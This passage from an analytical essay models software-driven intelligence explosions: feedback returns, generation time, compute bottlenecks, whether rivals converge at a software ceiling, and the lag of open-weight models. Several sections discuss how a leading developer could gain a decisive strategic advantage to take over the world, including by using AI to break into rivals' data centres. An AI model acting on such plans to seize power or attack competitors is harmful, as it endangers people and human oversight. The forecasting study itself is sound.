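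The starting value of r matters as much as the shape. If r starts at 3.6 under the straight-line rule, the loop finishes all 88 doublings in about eight months, and the last doubling takes more than half that time.

### What the simulation found

Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with inputs drawn from their ranges.

| AI progress achieved | Chance of fitting it into one year | Chance of fitting it into four months |
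|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

They round the first column to 60% and 20% and warn against taking more than one digit seriously. "Three years" means three years of progress at the recent pace, from software and compute together. Since the simulated company gets no new chips, it must make up for the missing compute gains with six years' worth of software progress in one year.

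The one-year results depend mostly on the initial speed-up, which the simulation draws from a range of 2 to 32, with each doubling equally likely. Even without acceleration from feedback, an initial speed-up of at least six would deliver three years of progress in one year, and a speed-up of at least twenty would deliver ten. The chances of drawing speed-ups that high are 60% and 17%, almost the same as the simulated results. Feedback makes more difference over four months. Without it, the chance of three years' progress would be 21% instead of 41%, and ten years' progress would be impossible.

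So the headline figures are only as reliable as the estimate of the initial speed-up. In a survey of five AI researchers, answers about the total speed-up suggested 10-fold, while answers about each source of gain separately suggested 28-fold. An estimate based on how much researchers thought losing compute would slow them down was 21-fold, and the model's equations give 15-fold. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower middle value of 8-fold, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements.

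Another version starts before full automation and lets AI's contribution grow over five years. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%, but this version also assumes higher returns and a more distant ceiling.

### Generation time

In the run that starts with r at 3.6, software quality doubles every 20 minutes at the fastest point, even though training a new model takes about three months. The equations assume that each improvement helps with the next one immediately, but in reality researchers first have to build it into a working system.

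Ord uses "generation time" for the time it takes to go around the loop once, which is different from the doubling time. If one loop doubles capability with each one-month pass and another quadruples it with each two-month pass, both have a doubling time of one month, but the second has twice the generation time.

The distinction matters because only a finite number of generations fit into a year if each takes at least, say, a week. Each adds a finite amount, so capability can't become infinite by any particular date, however large the jumps. That would require the generation time to shrink towards zero quickly enough. In an old example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. The faster computers let them achieve the next doubling in one year, the one after that in half a year, and so on, so the infinite series of doublings takes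 four years in total.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can rewrite its tool-management program in seconds, but that program is a small part of what makes it a good researcher. The gains from rewriting it would soon run out if the model itself didn't change, and improving the model through better pretraining takes months.

This suggests an explosion in four phases. While people do the research, capability grows exponentially, meaning by the same percentage each year. As AI takes over, generations get shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once generations can't get any shorter, capability grows exponentially again, but faster than in the first phase. Finally, capability levels off as it nears its ceiling. Growth in the third phase is exponential only if each generation improves the AI by the same proportion. If that proportion rose,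 growth could keep speeding up even with a fixed generation time.

Ord uses r for a different quantity, the power to which capability is raised in the equation dA/dt = kA^r. Davidson and Houlden's middle values give an r of 1.2 in their sense and 1.05 in his. The two are easy to confuse because both have their threshold at 1.

Davidson and Houlden tested the effect of retraining. In their test, a training run must take half as long each time the pace of progress doubles, and the developers spend some of their software gains on shortening it. The results changed by no more than two percentage points. However, the rule sets no minimum length for a training run, so the test doesn't answer Ord's objection.

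A partial way round the problem is to keep improving one model through post-training instead of starting again. Chan, Winter and colleagues, including the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, suggest this in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), but add that nobody knows how far it could go. Some gains in inference efficiency, such as better scheduling, need no retraining.

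### Whether the loop has reached the threshold

Chan and colleagues use estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9, from three areas of AI research. They leave out the ceiling and calculate that full automation would make progress ten times faster within about a year and a half if r stayed at those levels and nothing else slowed progress.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a more detailed estimate, treating AI research as a large set of tasks. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on them per unit of compute. Growth can keep speeding up without more chips or people, which is called an explosion here, only if both improve quickly enough.

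Making AI more efficient is not enough by itself, because people still have to do the tasks that haven't been automated. Under Tadepalli's main assumption about how well one task can make up for another, automating 90% of tasks could raise research output at most about 370-fold, even with unlimited compute. Making AI more capable is also not enough by itself, because the same chips have to cover more tasks.

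Tadepalli estimated a separate version of r for each.

- **Efficiency:** The compute needed for a fixed task has fallen about 2.5-fold a year, while staff at leading companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the logarithms of these growth rates gives an r of 1.07.
- **Capability:** METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that AI completes half the time. This has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli credits software with 46% of that growth and estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work. The resulting r is 3.45.

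All these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations from plausible ranges. Both values of r exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. In another 37%, only the r for efficiency did not exceed 1. Tadepalli says the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges used.

The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty, more than all the other inputs combined. One of the four estimates behind it is Gundlach and colleagues' figure for gains that don't depend on scale, which Tadepalli weighted at only one-sixth. If those were the only gains available on fixed chips, the efficiency r would be about 0.1 and the loop would slow down from the start.

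Cunningham and colleagues took a different route in September 2026. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and asked how much each extra point would have to help AI research. Their condition for acceleration is

return to research × extra research effort per index point × index points per unit of efficiency growth > 1

They set the first term at 1, because software efficiency and research inputs both seem to have roughly tripled each year. Past data suggest 6.5 for the third. The middle term must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. If efficiency rises by 1%, the index rises by 0.065 points. At 15% per point, that raises research effort by about 1%, which is just enough to produce another 1% of efficiency.

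Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have taken a gain of more than ninefold, and Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is probably too high.

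They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but that its strength is probably rising. Their average could hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last eight points, the gain would be 19% per point, above the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. If software efficiency has grown tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, and the other inputs stay the same, the threshold falls to about 7% and the loop has already passed it.

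I therefore don't think either calibration shows that the loop is safely below the threshold or about to cross it. Even a perfect measurement would leave part of the question open because, as Ord points out, returns over a limited period can't show whether growth will keep accelerating. Under the straight-line rule, a loop that started at Tadepalli's 1.07 would stop accelerating after covering less than 7% of the distance to the ceiling.

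### When experiments run short

Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute shortage that Erdil and Barnett expect to limit experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Davidson, calls such a shortage one of the strongest objections to a software explosion.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well extra thinking can replace experiments. The table shows how much research gets done when labour grows and compute doesn't, if the two start out equally important.

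| Increase in research labour | Research output if σ = 0.5 | If σ = 1 | If σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000-fold | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |
| Million-fold | 2.0 | 1,000 | 250,000 |

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, is below 1, output on fixed hardware hits a cap that more labour cannot raise. Davidson and Houlden assume σ is exactly 1, so their simulation has no such cap.

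Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. If companies can easily replace people with compute, they should have responded by using much more compute per employee.

They did, and the first estimate of σ was 2.58. But training runs also grew, so an experiment close to the size of the best model became more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu counted such experiments instead of raw compute, the estimate was −0.10. σ cannot be negative in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

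Neither result is reliable. The data include only 27 observations, one per company per year, and many of the wages are estimates. When Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated the price of compute, the first figure fell to 0.89, just below the critical value of 1.

The second result has a worse problem, which is that Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute for most years and assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, and they accept that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate suggesting that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%.

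In his paper with Houlden, Davidson replies that software has improved even though growing compute has not let companies run more of the largest experiments, because the models they were testing grew too. Post-training also depends less on large experiments. For these reasons, Davidson and Houlden reduced r only from 4 to 3 when they assumed that compute for experiments would stop growing.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill would cut it much further. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), they give compute about two-thirds of the weight in research. Only the inputs that make up the remaining third grow in a software-only loop, so the effective returns fall about threefold, to below 1. If Davidson and Houlden had divided by three at that step and kept their later adjustments in proportion, r would have started at about 0.5 instead of 1.2.

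A hard cap on research output would slow the loop long before it approached the ceiling. With β at 0.25, each doubling would take 19% longer than the last, so every four doublings would take twice as long as the previous four. Progress would continue but keep slowing, which is the kind of stall Erdil and Barnett expect.

The cap could rise if AI researchers got better at learning from small experiments. A company with enough research compute for one full-sized training run could instead run 1,000 experiments at a thousandth of the size. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already predict some results from very small runs, though this works least well for improvements that depend on scale. If better methods let researchers learn as much from runs a tenth as large, they could run ten times as many useful experiments on the same chips.

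## Whether a shared ceiling would bring rivals level

A developer that reaches the ceiling first can't improve its software any further on the chips it has, so a rival that keeps going should catch up. While the leader is still improving, however, even a short head start can put it far in front. Both effects follow from a simple approximation:

gap in capability ≈ lag × leader's speed

The lag is how much later the follower reaches any given level. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) illustrates this with two identical cars accelerating along the slip road to a motorway, one three seconds after the other. The second car stays three seconds behind, but the distance between them grows as they speed up. If the first car then has to stop, the second reaches it three seconds later.

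### A lag of three months

Suppose two developers have equal stocks of chips and one is three months behind the other. Before either automates its research, software improves tenfold a year, so the leader is ahead by a quarter of an order of magnitude, or a factor of 1.8. Once the leader automates its research, its software improves by one order of magnitude a month until it reaches a ceiling six orders of magnitude above where it started. The follower does the same three months later.

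| Month | Leader, orders of magnitude | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 8 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 9 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Between months 3 and 6, the leader's software is a thousand times as efficient as the follower's, a difference that would have taken three years to build up at the old pace. By month 9 the gap is gone. It takes three months to close after the leader stops, because it always equals what the leader gained over the previous three months.

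If the leader also has four times as many chips, it still has four times the effective compute when both sides' software is equal. That is a gap of 0.6 orders of magnitude (log₁₀ 4 ≈ 0.6), so the total gap peaks at 3.6 orders of magnitude and settles at 0.6 instead of zero. The remaining advantage equals about seven months of progress at the recent pace, and it lasts as long as the leader has four times as many chips.

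A real loop would probably slow down gradually. With Davidson and Houlden's middle values, three months of progress adds about one order of magnitude of training efficiency when the loop starts, but on average less than a tenth of an order of magnitude between the second year and the tenth. Two rivals on that path would have almost equally good software long before either got near the ceiling.

### Stalls at different heights

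The example assumes that both developers stop at the same level, but one may stall early because it lacks data or a better kind of algorithm. If the follower stalls at four orders of magnitude and the leader goes on to six, they stay two orders apart until the follower gets what it lacks, however short the original lag was.

How long that takes depends on what the rival lacks. An algorithm can be short enough for one departing employee to remember, so a leader whose only advantage is a new learning method might not stay ahead for long. A large collection of private data is much harder to copy. If the leader's systems have done millions of jobs for customers and learned from the results, a rival may have to find its own customers before it can learn the same things.

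Scale-dependent improvements would also make an advantage in chips more valuable. On the curves from the LSTM experiments, a transformer gains as much from four times the compute as an LSTM would from about seven times. Measured in LSTM compute, the leader's remaining advantage would be 0.8 orders of magnitude instead of 0.6.

### A follower with fewer chips

The example also assumes that the follower's loop is as fast as the leader's. That is unlikely if the follower has a quarter of the chips, because it can then run only a quarter as many automated researchers and experiments. In Davidson and Houlden's growth equation, multiplying both by four makes progress 4^0.6, or about 2.3, times as fast. The follower would therefore need nearly 14 months to gain the six orders of magnitude that the leader gains in six months.

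| | Follower with equal chips | Follower with a quarter of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Follower's software at month 6, orders of magnitude | 3 | 1.3 |
| Software gap at month 6 | 3 | 4.7 |
| Month when the software gap closes | 9 | 17 |
| Remaining gap in effective compute | 0 | 0.6 |

A fourfold advantage in chips matters much more while software is still improving than after it reaches the ceiling. With unequal hardware, the lag between rivals grows from three months to nearly eleven.

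Differences of this size exist between countries. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the United States has received 72% of the world's AI computing power delivered since 2022, and China about 10%. If two developers' stocks of computing power differed by the same factor of seven, the follower in the example would take until about month 23. No developer has all of its country's chips, so the ratio between the leading American and Chinese companies could be larger or smaller.

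A follower doesn't have to discover everything itself. It can read published research, hire the leader's staff, steal files or train on the outputs of the leader's models. This last method, distillation, is especially useful to a follower, which, unlike the leader, has a more capable model to learn from. But the leader can stop most of this by keeping its best models private. Kokotajlo points out that this costs money, since a company that doesn't sell its innovations may fall behind others that do. If the loop finished in six months, the leader would have less time to fall behind.

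### What a leader could do with the time

A leader with a thousandfold advantage for three months might be able to keep the gap from closing. It could buy up chips, lobby for rules that keep competitors out, or use its AI to break into their data centres. But it might not do any of this. The United States had the only nuclear weapons for four years after 1945 and didn't use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own.

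The leader could also move on to better hardware, which still has plenty of room for improvement. The same approximation applies to hardware. Worldwide additions of AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Bogaart and colleagues. If each developer's stock of chips grew at that rate and the leader stayed three months ahead, it would have 2.5^0.25, or 1.26, times as many chips as the follower, which is only a tenth of an order of magnitude. New chip designs also arrive slowly, so the follower would probably catch up in software before the leader had many improved chips.

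But that assumes the follower can buy chips on the same terms. If the leader used its three months to sign contracts for most of the factories' output, the follower would have equally good software but far less hardware to run it on. The leader could do the same with electricity supplies or sites for data centres.

### Cheap models under diminishing returns

Another argument for convergence doesn't involve a software ceiling. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compared a frontier developer that spends more on training every year with a "meek" one that never spends more than $1,000. They concluded that the difference between them would grow for a few years and then almost disappear.

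Their model starts from a version of the Chinchilla scaling curve, with C for effective training compute:

loss = 1.7 + 1,070 / C^0.155

At 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, $1,000 buys 10²⁰ FLOP, about a twentieth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-2. Both developers benefit from better algorithms, which multiply effective compute by 2.8 a year, and from cheaper hardware, which multiplies it by 1.4. The frontier developer also increases its spending about 3.6-fold a year. Its effective compute therefore grows 14-fold a year, while the meek developer's grows about fourfold. Their formula gives these results:

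| Years | Frontier developer's budget | Its loss | Meek developer's loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 |
| 3 | $46,000 | 1.95 | 2.15 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 1.71 | 1.80 | 0.09 |
| 20 | $110 trillion | 1.70 | 1.71 | 0.01 |

The difference peaks after a little over three years. Each tenfold increase in compute removes 30% of the avoidable loss, or 0.26 at the start. Once the avoidable loss is down to 0.01, another tenfold increase removes only 0.003, so the frontier developer spends more each time for a smaller improvement.

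The spending in the last row is roughly the whole world's yearly output, so nobody could pay it. Gundlach and colleagues tested a case in which the frontier developer's spending stops growing after five years. The difference between the losses changed little, because returns were already so low by then.

The result depends on diminishing returns to compute, and it assumes that algorithms keep improving forever. A software ceiling would slow the meek developer's progress. When algorithms and hardware both improve, its avoidable loss halves every 3.3 years. If only hardware improved, halving it would take 13 years. If the developer's chips stayed fixed as well, it would stop improving, and any remaining difference due to compute would be permanent.

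The model also assumes that all developers share the same algorithms. But during a software-only loop inside one company, most improvements would be secret at first, so the model's fourfold yearly growth for the meek developer would be too high, at least until the secrets leaked or others rediscovered them.

### Whether a small difference in loss matters

A difference of 0.01 in loss could still be important, as the earlier example of one decisive token in 10,000 showed. Gundlach and colleagues interpret such differences by calculating how much text an ideal judge would need to see to tell, with 95% confidence, which of two models predicts it better. The average is 2.65 divided by the difference in loss, which gives about 13 tokens when the difference is at its peak and 220 after 20 years. The models would therefore become hard to tell apart on ordinary text, though a judge who chose specialised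 material would need fewer tokens.

They also converted loss into scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and again the gap first grew and then closed. The frontier developer kept its advantage for longer when a task required several correct answers in a row.

For people who only want to run a model, convergence may be faster. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the model a user can run at a fixed price per token grows ninefold in size each year, after allowing for better software and cheaper chips. A model ten times as large corresponds to about 100 times as much training compute, so the user soon gets close to the best model available. In their data, models priced at 50 cents to $1 per million tokens converged with the best models on a harder version of MMLU. When they compared models of a fixed size, as a rough substitute for training cost, the gap with the best models seemed constant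 or growing. They call the data inconclusive.

Gundlach and colleagues explain convergence by saying that all models approach the same fixed target, the distribution of human text, which requires only so many abilities. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data change the target. A developer with more compute could generate harder problems for its models and keep teaching them new skills. Their main doubt is whether their model of convergence applies to that case. They also make an exception for competitive settings, where a rival can look for situations that the weaker system handles badly.

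### When the answer depends on the measure

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, found that the same two developers can converge on one measure of ability and move apart forever on another. Their team includes all three researchers behind the meek-models paper. They consider any measure P that never falls as compute rises, and two developers whose effective compute multiplies each year by a and by a larger number b. Both start at C₀. The measure is "meek" if the gap eventually vanishes for every such pair:

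P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀) → 0 as the number of years, t, grows

Every measure with an upper limit, such as a test marked out of 100, is meek, because both developers approach that limit. Measures without a limit are meek only if they grow more slowly than log log C, assuming they grow fairly smoothly.

The meek-models growth rates illustrate this. C grows roughly 14-fold a year for the frontier developer and 4-fold for the other. If ability is proportional to log₁₀ C, the frontier developer gains 1.15 points a year and the other 0.59, so the gap widens by more than half a point every year. If ability is instead proportional to the logarithm of log C, the gap approaches a constant. This is because the frontier developer's log C settles at about 1.9 times the other's, and a fixed ratio gives a fixed difference in logarithms. If ability grows more slowly still, the gap shrinks to zero.

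Very few unlimited measures grow that slowly. For example, the length of task an AI can complete, which METR measures, grows faster. Suppose a task consists of many steps and the AI fails if it gets any of them wrong. If the chance of an error at each step is e, the longest task the AI completes half the time has about 0.69/e steps. The table compares two developers before and after the leader cuts its error rate a hundredfold and the follower cuts its own tenfold.

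| Error rate per step | Success on a 10-step task | Longest task completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier: leader 0.1%, follower 1% | 99.0% and 90.4% | 693 and 69 steps |
| Later: leader 0.001%, follower 0.1% | 99.99% and 99.0% | 69,000 and 693 steps |

On the short task, the gap shrinks from nearly nine percentage points to one, but the leader's advantage in task length grows from tenfold to a hundredfold. The choice of model will soon hardly matter to somebody who needs a quick job done, but it will matter more and more to somebody who wants to hand over a year-long project. Fogelson and colleagues therefore argue that we have to decide which kind of improvement is valuable before asking whether developers are converging.

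Chess shows both effects. A program's strength relative to a fixed opponent can rise for a very long time, but its chance of beating a human champion can't exceed 100%. Any cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so an expensive computer has no advantage for that purpose, but when two programs play each other, the stronger one still wins more often.

Some rewards depend only on who is ahead. If a government gives its whole contract to the best model, the leader wins it even when the difference is tiny. Fogelson and colleagues say their framework doesn't cover such cases. A lead makes little difference to dangers that begin at a fixed threshold. Once a cheap model can guide a novice through the key steps in making a biological weapon, it matters little that a more expensive one can do it better. Restrictions on a rival's compute would only delay the rival from reaching that threshold.

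These results describe the long run if effective compute never stops growing. At a software ceiling with fixed chips, it does stop, so a fourfold advantage in compute stays fourfold and the gap can't widen forever, even on an unlimited measure. The value of that advantage depends on how ability rises with compute. If errors fall as slowly as the avoidable loss in the meek-models formula, the leader could complete tasks that are about 24% longer, which would leave the developers close to level. METR's measured task length has risen faster than that as effective compute has grown. On that trend, the leader could complete tasks about three times as long, an advantage that many customers would pay for.

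### The argument that a short lead is enough

The convergence argument covers little of what happens before the gap closes. In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that a lead of a few months to three years could give one developer a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to take over the world if it chose to. He thought a country 30 years ahead of all the others during the industrial revolution would have had that ability. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would give the same advantage. Technological leads of that length are fairly common.

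He later withdrew part of the argument because he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a company has 100 secret ideas and its rivals discover 100 ideas a year, so the company is a year ahead. If everyone's research becomes ten times as fast, the rivals need only five weeks to find the same 100 ideas, and the company would need 1,000 secrets to stay a year ahead. A lead measured in time therefore shrinks when the whole field speeds up, unless the leader produces ideas faster too.

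In Kokotajlo's example, the leading company discovers 10% of its ideas itself and gets the other 90% from public research, which helps its rivals equally. The company's lead in ideas grows slightly, but its lead in time shrinks sharply. He concluded that a decisive advantage becomes less likely the more widely progress is spread among developers.

This correction matters less for a software-only loop. If a company's own AI systems make nearly all its discoveries and it publishes none of them, rivals share in hardly any of its progress. The follower then stays at least three months behind, and three months covers more and more progress as the loop speeds up. A commenter added that leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, which may not speed up along with the research. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader, but was unsure whether it would help enough. He still thought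 a decisive advantage was more likely with AI than it had been with earlier technologies.

Ord also expects self-improvement to widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* says makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely. In the example above, the leader has about three months to exploit its largest advantage. Whether that is long enough depends less on AI than on how quickly the leader could turn better software into control over chips, money or weapons.

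Dominance over a nuclear-armed rival may be difficult to achieve. In a summary of a podcast interview about AI and nuclear war, Luisa Rodriguez writes that AI-guided strikes couldn't reach a command bunker 700 metres underground. She calls attempts at dominance a massive gamble even for a country that could make a 95% effective first strike. If the other side had 200 nuclear weapons, such a strike would leave it with ten. She suggests that cyberattacks on the networks connecting leaders to their weapons may be the more plausible danger.

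### Leads that grow through investment

A lead might also become permanent through ordinary economics. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, models two competing economies with advanced AI. The model tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their technology, how widely they use it, and how much hardware and, in some versions, capital they have. The leader has a decisive economic advantage when these gaps widen each other, so that it keeps pulling away and the follower finds it increasingly hard to compete.

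In Sytsma's simulations, better AI encourages wider use, which provides experience that improves the AI and money that pays for more hardware. This helps the leader pull ahead, but technology also spreads to the follower, and capital takes time to build up. Sytsma ran the model thousands of times with inputs from wide ranges. Either these last two forces were strong enough to bring the economies back together, or even a modest early lead grew into extreme dominance.

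An intelligence explosion was enough to produce dominance but wasn't necessary, because the leader could also pull away by learning from use or by reinvesting its profits. A shared software ceiling would therefore stop only one source of divergence. Suppose two economies have equally good AI and start with the same number of chips, but the leader's earlier profits let it expand its stock 2.5-fold a year while the follower's only doubles. The leader would have about three times as many chips as the follower after five years, and about nine times as many after ten.

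Sytsma found that the follower gains much more by acting while the gap is small. The follower could delay or prevent a lead that came from investment, but intervention generally did little once an intelligence explosion was under way. In the three-month example, the follower's best opportunity would come before the leader's loop started.

The model assumes that AI can replace human workers perfectly and that nobody loses control of it. It also uses linear equations with constant parameters, which can't represent feedback that weakens as software approaches a ceiling. The results therefore show how an economic lead could grow, but not whether it would survive a long period in which both sides had equally good software.

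### Who benefits from each kind of explosion

In its account of the three feedback loops, Forethought argues that power would be most concentrated if software improvements alone drove the explosion. Whoever started with the most chips and the best algorithms would improve fastest, without needing anyone else to contribute. Most AI chips and leading developers are in the United States, so one country or even one company could become dominant. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* similarly argues that if AI research were fully automated by the end of 2027, the explosion would probably come mostly from software, which would raise the risk of one laboratory or government gaining a decisive advantage.

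If progress also required better chips, companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would gain influence because they control essential parts of the supply chain. If it required many more factories, influence would also depend on mining, construction and energy. China and the Gulf states could play a much larger part because they can expand their industry quickly.

A low software ceiling would therefore change who was likely to win. In one scenario that Forethought considers fairly plausible, a rapid software explosion slows after about three orders of magnitude. Growth then comes from better chips and new factories, more slowly at first but eventually extremely fast. With a three-month lag and the speeds in the earlier example, the follower would catch up in software by month 6. The advantage could then pass to whoever built hardware fastest, who might be neither of the two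 original leaders.

Forethought puts the chance that software alone would produce accelerating progress at about 50%. Adding better chip technology raises the figure to about 75%, and adding chip production raises it to about 90%. These are rough guesses that leave out regulation and war, but they mean that competition need not end when software plateaus. The first developer to reach the plateau might use its time there to get ahead in the next stage.

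### The present lag

As of December 2026, the best AI model that anyone can download is about three months behind the best one that companies offer only as a service. Raschka (2026) calculated this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time. For each open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published its trained numbers, or weights, he looked up when a publicly available closed model first matched or beat its score.

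| Open-weight model | Days behind when its weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was the best of these on 3 December. It was 93 days behind, including the 29 days since its release. The best American one, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

How far open-weight models lag depends on what researchers measure. Averaged over several months, they were three months and about 7 points behind on Epoch AI's capabilities index in late 2025. Epoch AI put the gap at four months and 8 points for January to May 2026. In computer security, the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in October, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated four to seven months in July, down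 from six to ten for most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the gap has broadly held since then, while open models have become more capable.

Published tests may make the follower look better than it is. A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can prepare for public questions, deliberately or not. Measuring the lag in days can also understate the gap when models improve in jumps. Suppose the best closed score rises from 100 to 110 in January, and an open model scores 101 in May. By Raschka's method, the open model would be four months behind, although it is hardly better than the closed models of the previous year.

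The gap between rivals also depends on when they release their models. When Moonshot first offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service in October, it scored 55 on another Artificial Analysis index (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, and the next models he lists, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all tied at 53. Before the end of the year, Anthropic released a stronger model and the gap widened again. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, says open models are in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

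We would expect a fairly steady lag during rapid progress if followers were making the same gains as the leaders, only later. Followers can keep up under present conditions, when they can buy more chips every year, read published research and use the leaders' models, but this doesn't tell us what would happen if a leader kept its automated research secret. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so today's true lag could be longer.

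We also can't infer the distance to the ceiling from a steady lag, which would look the same whether two or ten orders of magnitude of improvement remained. Near a plateau, a lag measured in time would overstate the difference in capability. If the best model improved by only one point a year, a rival one point below it would be a year behind but almost as capable.
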